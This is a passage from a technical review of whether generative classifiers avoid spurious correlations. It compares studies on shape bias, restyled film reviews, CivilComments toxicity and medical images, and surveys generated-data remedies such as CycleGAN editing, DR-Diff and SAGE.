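Imagen's near-perfect score may have an even simpler cause. Its classifier shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of blurring or shrinking pictures on a discriminative CLIP model whose shape bias was 60%. The bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, and the paper concludes that blurring alone can account for Imagen's result. This doesn't explain the other two models' scores, because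 Stable Diffusion worked at 512 × 512 pixels and Parti at 256 × 256. Parti doesn't use diffusion noise either, but it does convert pictures to discrete codes, which raised shape bias in the experiments of Mao and colleagues.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) removed most of these complications by changing only the training objective. They used a joint energy-based model, a single network whose outputs give both the probability of each label and a score for how probable the image is. A setting α moves training from purely discriminative, at 0, to purely generative, at 1. They trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data.

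Shape bias increased steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed models. The purely generative version wasn't trained to classify, so its score was unreliable. The generative objective seems to have an effect of its own, but a smaller one than the pretrained models' scores of 92% to 99% would suggest. The result also differs from the CivilComments test, where adding a model of the input changed nothing, possibly because the energy-based model uses the same outputs to classify images and to model how probable they are. Learning which images are probable therefore directly changes the label scores.

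A model that ignores texture can still use the background as a shortcut. Chang Ortega and colleagues came closer to testing for this when they compared the parts of a photograph that influenced each model with the parts that people had clicked on as useful for recognising the object. The two matched best at α = 0.3. As the generative share increased beyond that, the parts that influenced the models became less concentrated on the object.

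## Size-matched tests that reach the opposite result

*Generative vs. Discriminative*, a 2026 workshop paper by researchers at Amazon, tested generative classifiers under tighter controls and reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. Its generative classifiers did worse than discriminative ones on minority groups, both on artificial data and on text. The two studies' results differ even on CivilComments, the collection of online comments that both used. Much of that difference may come from how readily each classifier labels a comment toxic.

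### Two networks trained alike

Li and colleagues compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression in their Gaussian example. The Amazon researchers objected that the methods differ in more than their objectives. Linear discriminant analysis has an exact formula for its solution, which is an advantage when the data match the normal distributions it assumes. Logistic regression approaches its solution step by step and can end up with a poor boundary when there are many features and few examples.

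The size-matched tests compared two neural networks. The discriminative network, a multilayer perceptron with 17,410 parameters, predicts the label from the features. The generative network, MADE, has 18,440 parameters. For each label, it predicts the mean and variance of every feature from the features before it, then multiplies the resulting normal densities to get p(x | label). Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units and use the same optimiser, batch size and stopping rule. MADE's parameter count includes connections fixed at zero so that no feature can help predict itself, so it uses somewhat fewer parameters than the count suggests.

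The data follow the earlier Gaussian example. The spurious feature again agrees with the label 90% of the time, but it now has its own normally distributed noise. The researchers tested both networks on new data with the same correlation and on data without the spurious feature.

The perceptron was more accurate than MADE at every data size, both overall and in the worst group, and more data did not fully correct MADE's errors. Adding up to 64 noise features brought MADE close to random guessing but barely affected the perceptron. When the core feature became more informative, the perceptron improved but MADE stayed about the same.

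Some of this looks like poor model fit rather than reliance on a shortcut. On ordinary data, where the correlation holds, a classifier that used only the spurious feature would be correct up to 90% of the time, so the shortcut can't explain near-random accuracy there. Noise features have the same distribution under both labels and should cancel out of Bayes' rule. But if MADE makes a small independent error on each one, the errors add up, and 64 noise features produce about 5.7 times as much total error as two. Li and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on fit in Waterbirds, where it fell once their diffusion model began to overfit.

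The researchers repeated the experiment with two small transformers. The discriminative one took all the features as input at once, and the generative one predicted each feature from the earlier ones. The discriminative transformer again had the higher worst-group accuracy.

### A feature with two peaks

MADE has a further handicap that matching the number of parameters does not remove. Suppose the spurious feature is centred on +1 or −1, with standard deviation *s*. Under the label +1, its distribution is

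0.9 × N(1, *s*²) + 0.1 × N(−1, *s*²)

When *s* is small, this distribution has a large peak at +1 and a small one at −1. MADE can only output a single normal distribution for each feature. Once the label is known, the other features carry no information about which peak an example belongs to, so MADE's best fit is a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36 + *s*², which has one broad peak between the two real ones.

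The next table gives the evidence for the label +1, in nats, when the spurious feature equals +1. The figures follow from the two distributions and do not come from the paper.

| Standard deviation *s* | Correct evidence | Best single normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 4.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| 1.0 | 1.42 | 1.18 |

When the peaks are well separated, the best version of MADE gives the spurious feature almost twice as much weight as it should. Linear discriminant analysis made the same error in the earlier example. MADE gives the feature slightly too little weight when the peaks overlap.

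On these data, the best version of MADE is the same classifier as linear discriminant analysis, so replacing one with the other changed how the model is fitted but not what it can express. That classifier's boundary is straight because the fitted variance is the same for both labels. The paper reports curved, distorted boundaries for MADE, so training must have added errors.

The generative transformer also outputs normal distributions, so it has the same restriction and isn't an independent check. Letting both generative models output a mixture of two normal distributions would remove the restriction. If the gap in worst-group accuracy then closed, the cause would be the shape of the outputs rather than the generative objective. Language models give each possible next word its own probability, which avoids this problem, so the results on text need a different explanation.

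### Film reviews in two styles

For the first text experiment, the researchers took SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and had a language model rewrite them in either Gen Z slang ("lowkey intense") or imitation Shakespearean English. In the most confounded version, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. The test sentences had random styles.

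The researchers compared BERT, a discriminative model that reads the whole sentence at once, with a generative classifier built on GPT-2, which scores the sentence word by word under each label. BERT has about 110 million parameters and the GPT-2 classifier has about 137 million, and the two also differ in architecture and pretraining. The researchers therefore treat the text experiments as evidence about commonly used models, not as proof that the training objective caused the difference in results.

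At 90/10, worst-group accuracy was near zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. Random guessing would score 50%, so both models were following the style most of the time, and GPT-2 almost always did. The researchers point out that if the models were generally weak at reading Shakespearean English, accuracy would have dropped on both positive and negative Shakespearean sentences, not only where style and sentiment conflicted.

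GPT-2 scored lower than BERT at every correlation strength tested, starting from 50/50, where style carries no information about sentiment. Any gap at 50/50 therefore has another cause. The gap also widened steadily as the correlation grew, which is better evidence that the correlation hurt GPT-2 more than BERT.

The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but this can't come from the test with random styles. Each combination of style and sentiment makes up about a quarter of that test, so a model that fails completely on one combination can score at most about 75%. The 90% was probably measured on sentences that kept the training correlation, where following the style alone would score 90%.

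The researchers attribute the failure to the low probability a generative classifier gives to examples that break the correlation. But a low probability causes an error only if the probability under the other label is higher.

A more specific explanation is that GPT-2 counts the style too many times. At 90/10, the style of a whole sentence provides log 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence about the label. A perfectly fitted model would get most of this from the first few words, and after that, further slang would be about equally probable under both labels. An imperfect model might keep adding a little evidence for style at every word. Suppose the style points to the wrong label and the words that express the sentiment provide 4 nats for the right one. The correct total is 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 nats for the right label. If the model adds an extra 0.2 nats for style at each of 20 words, the total falls to −2.2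 and the model chooses the wrong label. Nobody has measured whether this happens in GPT-2.

### Toxic comments

The researchers defined the CivilComments groups by label and mentions of eight identities, such as "muslim", "black" or "female". They also added two variants that learn to predict text but produce the label in a single pass. In one, GPT-2 predicts the label after the comment, as in Li and colleagues' test. In the other, a BERT-style model learns to fill in hidden words, always including the label. Each table cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The first three columns show models trained from scratch.

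| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| BERT-style, label hidden | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

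The smallest generative model, with a worst-group accuracy of zero, seems to be the most dramatic failure, but it had probably just learned to answer "not toxic" every time. That answer would have an accuracy equal to the share of non-toxic comments and would get every toxic comment wrong. The paper's third measure, weighted F1, supports this. For each label,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

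and weighted F1 averages the two values by how common each label is. If 88.6% of comments are non-toxic, always answering "not toxic" gives 0.886 × 1.772 / 1.886 = 0.832, and the paper reports 0.833. The smallest BERT-style variant has the same three scores, which would be an odd coincidence if either model were using the text. A model that ignores the comment can't be relying on the identities mentioned in it.

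The larger models are better evidence because they do use the text. Generative GPT-2 scored 27.1% to 36.7% in the worst group, while BERT models of the same three sizes scored 42.2% to 44.8%. But the generative models were barely more accurate overall than a model that always answers "not toxic", and the pretrained one was slightly less accurate.

A low worst-group score could mean that a model handles comments about one identity badly, or that it misses toxic comments of every kind. To estimate which, we can calculate the total number of errors from the published accuracy, then use the published weighted F1 to divide them into misses and false alarms. The estimates below assume that 11.4% of comments are toxic, and rounding in the published scores could shift them by about two points.

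| Model | All toxic comments, estimated | Worst group, reported |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 30.3 million | 54% | 43.3% |
| Generative GPT-2, 30.3 million | 32% | 27.1% |
| BERT, 120.4 million | 50% | 42.2% |
| Generative GPT-2, 120.4 million | 42% | 36.7% |
| BERT, pretrained | 55% | 44.8% |
| Generative GPT-2, pretrained | 37% | 32.8% |

The worst group almost certainly consists of toxic comments, since all six models classify about 95% or more of the non-toxic comments correctly. BERT's accuracy is 8 to 11 points lower on the worst group than on toxic comments in general, while generative GPT-2's is only 4 to 6 points lower, which is also a smaller drop in proportion. Generative GPT-2 scores lower on the worst group mainly because it misses more toxic comments in general, so these results are only weak evidence that it relies more on the demographic cue.

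### Two results on one benchmark

The next table sets the Amazon results for the largest models trained from scratch beside those of Li and colleagues.

| What the model predicts | Li and colleagues, average / worst group | Amazon, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 91.4 / 35.7 | 91.9 / 42.2 |
| Text, then label from text | 91.7 / 35.4 | 92.1 / 54.0 |
| Text from label | 79.8 / 61.4 | 90.0 / 36.7 |

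The generative classifier has the highest worst-group accuracy in one study and the lowest in the other. Its average accuracy also differs by ten points between the studies, which is probably a clue to the cause. Li and colleagues' generative classifier made almost twice as many errors as it would have by always answering "not toxic". It must have wrongly flagged many non-toxic comments, roughly 18% of them if its accuracy on toxic comments was no lower than its worst-group accuracy. The corresponding estimate for Amazon's three larger generative models is 3% to 5%. A classifier that flags more comments as toxic will catch more of the toxic ones in every group, whether or not it uses the demographic cue.

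One possible reason is the label prior, the probability of each label before the classifier reads the comment. With 11.4% toxic comments, the true prior favours "not toxic" by log(0.886 / 0.114) = 2.05 nats. Li and colleagues' text classifier compares only the probabilities of the text given each label, so it treats the labels as equally common. It therefore gives a comment with a true 25% chance of being toxic a probability of 72%, and labels it toxic. Their two other models learn the prior, so the comparison changes the threshold as well as the objective.

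The Amazon paper also describes its prior as uniform, but its formula sums the log-probabilities of every position in the sequence, including the label. If the code follows the formula and the model scores the label, the learned prior still affects the classification. This would help explain why the generative models classified so few comments as toxic.

The difference in model selection pushes the results in the same direction. Li and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. The Amazon researchers selected by weighted F1, where toxic comments have only 11.4% of the weight. Always answering "not toxic" scores 0.83 on weighted F1 but only 0.5 on class-balanced accuracy, so selecting by weighted F1 can keep a model that selecting by class-balanced accuracy would rule out.

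Other differences seem less important:

- Pretraining can't be the main cause, because the Amazon models trained from scratch also did worse than BERT.
- The size of Li and colleagues' generative model is within the range tested at Amazon.
- Both studies took CivilComments from the same benchmark collection, WILDS, so their groups are probably similar.

The Amazon researchers trained each text model with a single random seed, so small differences between their models may be chance.

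Comparing the models at equal average accuracy would remove the effect of the threshold. The effective robustness that Li and colleagues found on CivilComments could still come from the threshold, because their discriminative runs varied learning rate, weight decay and dropout, but not the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Their class-balanced baseline suggests that the generative classifier's advantage might be small, because it came within 3.3 points of that classifier in the worst group and made half as many errors overall. Researchers could make the comparison without new training by lowering the discriminative model's threshold in small steps and raising the generative model's.

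### Learning the text but predicting the label directly

The one-pass variants beat BERT in five of the eight comparisons in the Amazon table, and beat generative GPT-2 in seven, with one tie. The researchers conclude that a model's reliance on shortcuts depends on how it turns its knowledge of the text into a label, as well as on what it learns in training.

The two ways of using GPT-2 weigh evidence differently. In the generative classifier, an error at any word goes into the comment's total. In the variant with the label last, the model learns from labelled examples how much weight to give the whole comment. If slang goes with a positive label 90% of the time in those examples, the model can learn to count slang once.

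That advantage depends on learning the label well, which may be hard for a small model. In a 100-word comment, the label is about 1% of what the model has to predict. This may be why both variants nearly or completely failed at 3.3 million parameters, while a BERT of the same size, trained only on labels, scored 38.1% in the worst group.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model that predicted the text first and the label last did no better than one that predicted only the label. Their model was within the size range of the Amazon models that did improve, so size doesn't explain the difference. It could come from the selection rule or from the comparison with BERT, which has a different architecture from GPT-2. Li and colleagues used one architecture for all three models, so their comparison is better controlled.

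### Synthetic brain images

Another study tested a generative classifier on medical images. Emma Stanley, Nils Forkert and Matthias Wilms of the University of Calgary presented *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?* at a medical imaging conference in February 2025, according to the conference schedule, SPIE's *MI25 Technical Program* (2025). The subtitle calls the study an initial investigation using synthetic brain images.

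Synthetic images are useful here because researchers can decide exactly which bias to add. In scans from real hospitals, nobody knows all the sources of bias, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier has avoided them. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in medical imaging AI* (2023) describes SimBA, a tool for generating synthetic images with chosen biases, which Stanley and colleagues had introduced earlier that year.

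*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the Amazon researchers, cites the Calgary study alongside that of Li and colleagues as evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. This second-hand summary gives the direction of the result but no figures for its size. The Calgary study is another result in favor of generative classifiers, but it can't explain why the other studies disagree.

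### Does the most consistent feature win?

Li and colleagues proposed that generative classifiers favour whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently. This could reconcile the conflicting results, since a generative classifier would then follow a shortcut when the spurious feature is more consistent than the core feature and avoid it when the core feature is more consistent. The next table applies the idea to the cases where both features' rates of agreement with the label are at least roughly known.

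| Case | Core feature agrees with label | Spurious feature agrees with label | Generative classifier relied more on | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 75% | 90% | Colour | Yes |
| Gaussian example, clear core feature | Nearly 100% | 90% | Core feature | Yes |
| Gaussian example, noisy core feature | 95% | 90% | Core feature, slightly | Partly |
| Waterbirds | Nearly 100% | Most pictures | Bird | Yes |
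| Faces with blue squares | Nearly 100% | 90% of blond people | Square | No |
| Restyled film reviews | Nearly 100% | 90% | Style | No |

The coloured digits fit the hypothesis well, but the ordinary classifier that Yang and colleagues tested also relied on colour. The case therefore shows that the hypothesis can explain a failure, but not that generative classifiers are especially prone to relying on colour.

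In the noisy Gaussian example, the core feature is still more consistent than the spurious one, but linear discriminant analysis favoured it only slightly and did worse than logistic regression on minority examples. A model can therefore favour the more consistent feature and still be misled by the spurious one.

The results on faces and film reviews contradict the hypothesis more directly. Hair colour defines the label "blond", and the rewritten sentences were meant to keep their sentiment, so the core feature should almost always agree with the label in both cases. The generative classifiers followed the spurious feature anyway. A defender could reply that the hypothesis should concern how consistently the model can detect a feature, and that a blue square is easier to detect than hair colour. That version is more plausible, but it can't predict a result until someone measures how well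 the model detects each feature.

The Amazon test with MADE could support or contradict the hypothesis, depending on the core feature's standard deviation. A normally distributed core feature agrees with the label more than 90% of the time only if its mean is at least 1.28 standard deviations from zero. The researchers tried means from 0.25 to 1.25. If the standard deviation was 1, none of these is large enough, so the hypothesis would predict reliance on a clean spurious feature. If it was 0.5, the three largest means pass the threshold, and the hypothesis would predict the opposite for them. MADE also failed to improve as the core feature became more informative. The hypothesis doesn't predict this, but a poor model fit could also cause it.

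*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a related error, in which a classifier asked for the colour of one fruit gives the typical colour of another fruit in the picture. The diffusion classifier chose the right colour 21.2% of the time and the other fruit's typical colour 64% of the time. The baseline was more biased, at 11.2% and 86.7%, but was much better at naming the colour of a single fruit (95.8% against 77.6%). When the fruits had unnatural colours, both models chose the right colour more often than the other fruit's. The diffusion classifier thus relied less than the baseline on the usual link between fruit and colour, but still made the error in most pictures. The training set was not controlled, so it is impossible to say how consistent that link was.

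Counting the style too many times would explain the film review results better than consistency does, because slang affects most of the words in a sentence and sentiment only a few. It fits the Waterbirds result less well, because the background covers much of the picture and the generative classifier still did well. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the agreement between style and sentiment at 90% while changing the number of restyled words in each sentence. GPT-2's worst-group accuracy should stay about the same if only consistency matters, but should fall as the number of restyled words rises if the model counts the style again at every word.

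## Training other models on data from a confounded generator

Researchers sometimes train a second model on generated pictures, often because real examples of some kind are scarce. If that model classifies cows and camels, it learns from the pairings of animal and ground in those pictures. The classifier can therefore pick up a correlation that the generator absorbed, and a generator that weakens the correlation can help to remove it.

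### How the correlation carries over

Suppose someone mixes real and generated pictures, and both sets contain cows and camels equally often and grass and sand equally often. The correlation in the mix is then a weighted average,

r_mix = (1 − g) × r_real + g × r_generated

where g is the generated share. The real pictures here are those of the cow table, with a correlation of 0.8, and half of the mix is generated. The last column concerns a perfectly fitted classifier. It gives the reliability with which the classifier must read an animal's shape before it calls a clear cow on sand a cow.

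| Generator | Correlation in its pictures | Correlation in the mix | Animals off their usual ground in the mix | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the data | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | Over 90% |
| Drops the minority groups | 1 | 0.9 | 5% | Over 95% |
| Draws animal and ground independently | 0 | 0.4 | 30% | Over 70% |
| Reverses the proportions | −0.8 | 0 | 50% | Over 50% |

Choosing the animal and the ground independently in the generated pictures only halves the correlation, because the real half of the mix is still correlated. With nine generated pictures for every real one, the correlation would fall to 0.08. If 90% of the generated animals are on unusual ground, one generated picture per real one cancels the correlation. A single diffusion model can belong in different rows of the table, depending on its sampler settings.

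A faithful generator keeps the proportions the same but doubles the number of pictures of cows on sand. This could help a classifier with little training data, provided the new pictures differ from the few real ones the generator was trained on.

The effect can build up when each generator trains on the previous one's output. Suppose each generator produces minority examples at half the rate found in its training data. If each trains only on the previous generator's pictures, the minority share of the training data falls from 10% to 1.25% in three rounds, and the correlation rises to 0.975. If half of every training set is still the original real pictures, the share settles at 6.7% and the correlation at 0.87. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies such loops in language models that write biographies, starting from 27,752 real ones. It covers both training a fresh model on each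 new synthetic collection and continuing to train the same model on its own output. The paper's subtitle refers to the outcome as bias amplification.

A single round of training on generated data may do little harm. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) looked at a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models can take a shortcut by answering "yes" when the two sentences share many words. The generated examples had more of this overlap than the originals, and the overlap was linked slightly more strongly to the answer "yes". Models trained on them did almost as well as usual on general tests but fell behind on a test aimed at the shortcut. The paper concludes that reinforcing the shortcut in this way would probably not cause significant problems, though it covers only one kind of shortcut.

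*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses bias amplification to help with debiasing. It trains a diffusion model on biased pictures, generates new ones that mostly follow the bias, and trains a deliberately biased classifier on the generated pictures. An existing debiasing method then uses that classifier. Because the classifier isn't trained on the real pictures, it can't memorise their minority examples. Memorising them would make it less biased and so less useful.

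### Tumours added and removed by image translation

A generator can also change the core feature while the label stays the same. Cohen, Luck and Honari showed this with two types of brain scan, Flair and T1, in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained a CycleGAN, which learns to convert one type into the other without matched pairs. One generator converts Flair scans to T1, and a discriminator compares the results with real T1 scans. A second generator turns the converted scans back into Flair, and training penalises any difference from the originals.

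If the real T1 scans contain no tumours, the discriminator can use a tumour to identify a scan as generated, so the generator can lower its loss by removing tumours. Converting the scan back doesn't reliably prevent this. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes how a CycleGAN can hide features of the original in the converted scan, and the second generator can use these to restore what the first removed.

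Half of the Flair training scans had tumours, while the share of T1 training scans with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Cohen and colleagues then converted 300 unseen scans, 53% of them with tumours, and used a classifier to detect tumours in the results. The higher the share of tumours in the T1 training scans, the more often the classifier detected one in the converted scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the sample pictures also show tumours appearing, growing and vanishing as the training mix changes.

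Two other models were trained on matched pairs of scans. A conditional GAN, whose discriminator also sees the original scan, gave steadier results, though its pixel error still varied with the share of tumours in its training scans. A model trained only to minimise pixel differences had the least bias and failed mainly when its training scans contained no tumours.

Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret converted scans directly, but did not discourage using them to train other models. However, if the conversion removes a tumour and the scan keeps the label "tumour", a model trained on that scan learns from a wrong label. The 2021 review suggests an extra penalty for changes inside areas that annotators have marked, but this would work only for features that someone thought to mark.

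### Steering a GAN

The ground can't be identified as spurious from pooled pictures alone, so a generator needs labels, data from several environments or a causal graph before it can reliably draw animal and ground independently. This makes the remedy partly circular, because the generator is supposed to supply the missing cows on sand but first needs some cows on sand, or knowledge from elsewhere, to learn that the ground can change without the animal.

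*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* relies on class labels and an assumption about the latent space. It uses BigGAN, which generates a picture from random noise and a class label. The researchers identified the 60 directions in which BigGAN's internal values vary most, which tend to change things like viewpoint and background. They then moved each picture a random distance along these directions, in the same way for every class. For the cow table, this would mean choosing the ground at random, with the same probabilities for cows and camels.

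The next table gives accuracy on ObjectNet, the photographs with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints, for two sizes of classifier.

| Training pictures | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 24.4% | 37.4% |
| Real and ordinary BigGAN samples | 23.7% | 36.4% |
| Real and steered BigGAN samples | 25.7% | 39.2% |

All these classifiers also trained on rotated and recoloured copies of the pictures. Without those copies, ordinary BigGAN samples helped slightly instead of hurting, but steered samples still did better. Steered samples also did better when classifiers trained on generated pictures alone. Those classifiers scored at most 45.1% on real ImageNet photographs with steered samples and at most 42.7% with ordinary ones. The gains are consistent but small, and ObjectNet changes several things at once, so they don't show how much of the link between object and background disappeared.

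The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. Let P(y | do(x)) be the probability of label y if an experimenter set the picture to x, and let z be the steering. Then

P(y, x | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z)

The researchers choose the steering that makes real pictures most probable, because this narrows the interval. But any one photograph has a tiny probability, so the interval still covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The measured accuracies support the method better than the bound does.

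### Editing one attribute at a time

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, used labels for both features. They measured confounding as the correlation between two attributes, then generated pictures to reduce it. For the data in the cow table, their method would train a CycleGAN on cows on sand and cows on grass to turn sand into grass. Applied to camels on sand, it would produce camels on grass. A second CycleGAN, trained on camels, could put cows on sand. Editing every majority picture once and adding the results to the data would lower the correlation from 0.8 to about −0.05.

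A CycleGAN may change the animal along with the ground, so Reddy and colleagues added two fixed networks that compare each picture before and after the edit. One penalises the generator if the chosen attribute has not changed, and the other penalises it if the attribute that should stay the same has changed. In a test on faces, leaving out these penalties lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 73.7%.

They tested the method on three sets of handwritten digits and on faces. Each digit had its usual colours or textures in about 95% of the training pictures, but these features varied freely in the test pictures. The test on faces was to recognise blond hair on men. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on real and generated pictures.

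| Source of extra pictures | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| Conditional GAN | 41.9% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 71.0% |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 49.6% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 71.5% |
| The same with a heavier prior penalty | 51.2% | 51.6% | 33.9% | 74.3% |
| Edited pictures | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

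This is a rare direct comparison of GANs and Gaussian models as sources of training data on the same confounded pictures. The GAN lowered accuracy on all three sets of digits, while the autoencoder with the heavier penalty raised it. The GAN may have strengthened the link between digit and colour or just produced worse digits, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Editing worked much better than either, although it depended on the few minority examples. A classifier trained only on those examples, the 5% of digits that were unconfounded, scored between 17% and 34%, worse than one trained on all the data. A CycleGAN could apparently learn the edit from these examples even though they were too few to train a classifier.

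### Correcting a diffusion model

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* starts from a trained diffusion model that takes both the label and other known attributes as inputs. For the cow table, the label would be the animal and the other attribute would be the ground. A user can remove the correlation by requesting animal and ground independently, but the model was trained on few images of cows on sand and may generate them badly. The paper's method, DR-Diff, fine-tunes the model for the combinations the user intends to request.

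The user therefore has to specify a target distribution. In the paper, it keeps the frequency of each label and each attribute and makes the two independent. Every training example gets the weight

w = p(label) / p(label | attributes)

which is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for a cow on grass and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a cow on sand. With these weights, all four combinations count equally. DR-Diff then trains the model to predict

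base prediction + η × w × (true noise − base prediction)

where the base prediction comes from the model before fine-tuning and η sets the size of the correction.

A doubly robust estimator combines two estimates and gives the right answer if either one is right. Here the two estimates are the base model and the weights. The paper claims only a "pseudo-doubly robust" property. The correction averages zero when the base model is already right, so wrong weights do no harm. If the base model is wrong, good weights guarantee an improvement but not a correct model.

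The proof shows that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, fine-tuning multiplies the base model's error by 1 − ηw, so the error shrinks only if ηw is between 0 and 2. The paper sets η to 1 and caps the weights at 1.9. For the cow table, these settings would reduce the squared error by 80% for cows on grass but by only 19% for cows on sand, where the correction overshoots. Setting η to 0.2 without a cap would remove the error for cows on sand and reduce the squared error for cows on grass by 21%. Real fine-tuning stops short of a perfect fit, so the paper's experiments need not follow this pattern.

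In those experiments, the researchers measured the distance between generated and true points for very rare combinations. On simple clusters, DR-Diff barely changed the median distance, from 0.73 for the base model to 0.72. On harder spiral data, it lowered the distance from 4.79 to 3.66, about as much as training a new model with the weights did. In a separate run on the spirals with random weights, the distance fell only from 4.57 to 4.23, so accurate weights mattered when the base model was poor.

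The researchers also used generated examples to retrain two classifiers, once each. One predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. Among students who failed, it wrongly predicted a pass far more often for white students than for others, and DR-Diff reduced this gap from 51 to 44 points. Duplicating the real examples that a classifier got wrong reduced it more, to 31. The other classifier detects toxic comments and wrongly flags harmless ones more often if they mention Black people. DR-Diff reduced that gap from 8.2 to 4.6 points, while duplication widened it to 11.9. But the classifier also caught fewer of the toxic comments that mention Black people, 40.3% instead of 46.5%.

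### Recent tests with rebalanced pictures

Two 2026 studies tested generated medical images as a remedy. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) selected images so that a disease was strongly correlated with the patient's sex. It trained three generative models on this biased set and used each to make one synthetic image per real one, with the proportions reversed, as in the last row of the first table above. Classifiers trained on the real and synthetic images together did better on unbiased test images at every level of bias, and also when only some of the generators' training images had labels.

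*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) linked fluid around the lungs to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, then added versions of the images showing the other view. The added views made the classifier rely less on the direction of the X-ray without making it worse at detecting fluid. The comparison sets were the same total size but used repeated or conventionally altered images, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

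Often nobody has labelled the spurious feature. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) instead used a pretrained image encoder to group similar pictures within each class into clusters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from any chosen cluster, then generated most pictures from the small clusters. The table compares worst-group accuracy under this method with that from asking the original Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" each class.

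| Dataset | Real pictures | With generic pictures | With targeted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 65.6% | 70.3% |

Each figure comes from one random seed. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation between runs of the ordinary classifier was 4.2 points, so the differences there could be due to chance. On CelebA, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

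A much smaller set of generated pictures made a larger difference. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the real Waterbirds pictures, then retrained only its last layer on 468 generated ones, spread evenly over the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 88.6%, compared with 89.7% when they used a balanced set of real pictures. This may be because adding generated pictures to the training set only dilutes the correlation, while the retrained layer learns from the balanced pictures alone.

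### The information each remedy requires

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used existing models to outline the animal and paint a new background around it, such as a lake or a forest. They therefore didn't have to learn how to separate animal from background using confounded pictures. They then trained a classifier to represent the same animal similarly on every background.

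The table uses the example of cows and camels to show what this and the other remedies rely on. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, none of them uses several environments.

| Method | Information used | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a GAN | Class labels; directions that change the ground alike for every class | Steering may change the animal too, or leave part of the background correlated with it |
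| Editing one attribute | Labels for animal and ground; minority examples; a causal graph in which neither feature causes the other | With no cows on sand, the CycleGAN has nothing from which to learn the edit |
| DR-Diff | Labels for the animal and all confounding attributes; examples of every combination; a causal graph | An unrecorded confounder keeps its effect; an empty combination has an infinite weight and no examples |
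| Reversed proportions | Labels for both features, at least for some pictures | The user can't request the rare combinations |
| Clusters (SAGE) | Class labels; a pretrained encoder and generator; minority examples that form clusters | Clusters may follow pose or lighting, so the ground stays unbalanced |
| New backgrounds | Labels for animal and ground; pretrained models that can outline the animal | A wrong outline changes the animal or leaves the old ground in place |

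Someone who has labels for both features may not need a generator. They can remove the correlation in the cow table using only real pictures, by giving each cow on sand nine times the weight of a cow on grass, and each camel on grass nine times the weight of a camel on sand. A fair test of a generator therefore compares it with reweighting that uses the same labels.

On Waterbirds, the advantage is small at best. Yadav and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% for their full method and 91.6% for Group DRO, which uses the same labels to give more weight to the group with the highest loss. Without the step that matches an animal across backgrounds, their generated pictures gave only 89.6%.

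On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the full method scored 81.7% and Group DRO 67.1%. In the training pictures, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. There are no cats on benches to reweight, so a method has to get them from somewhere else. Yadav and colleagues got new backgrounds from an image model trained on other data, not from a generator trained only on the confounded pictures.
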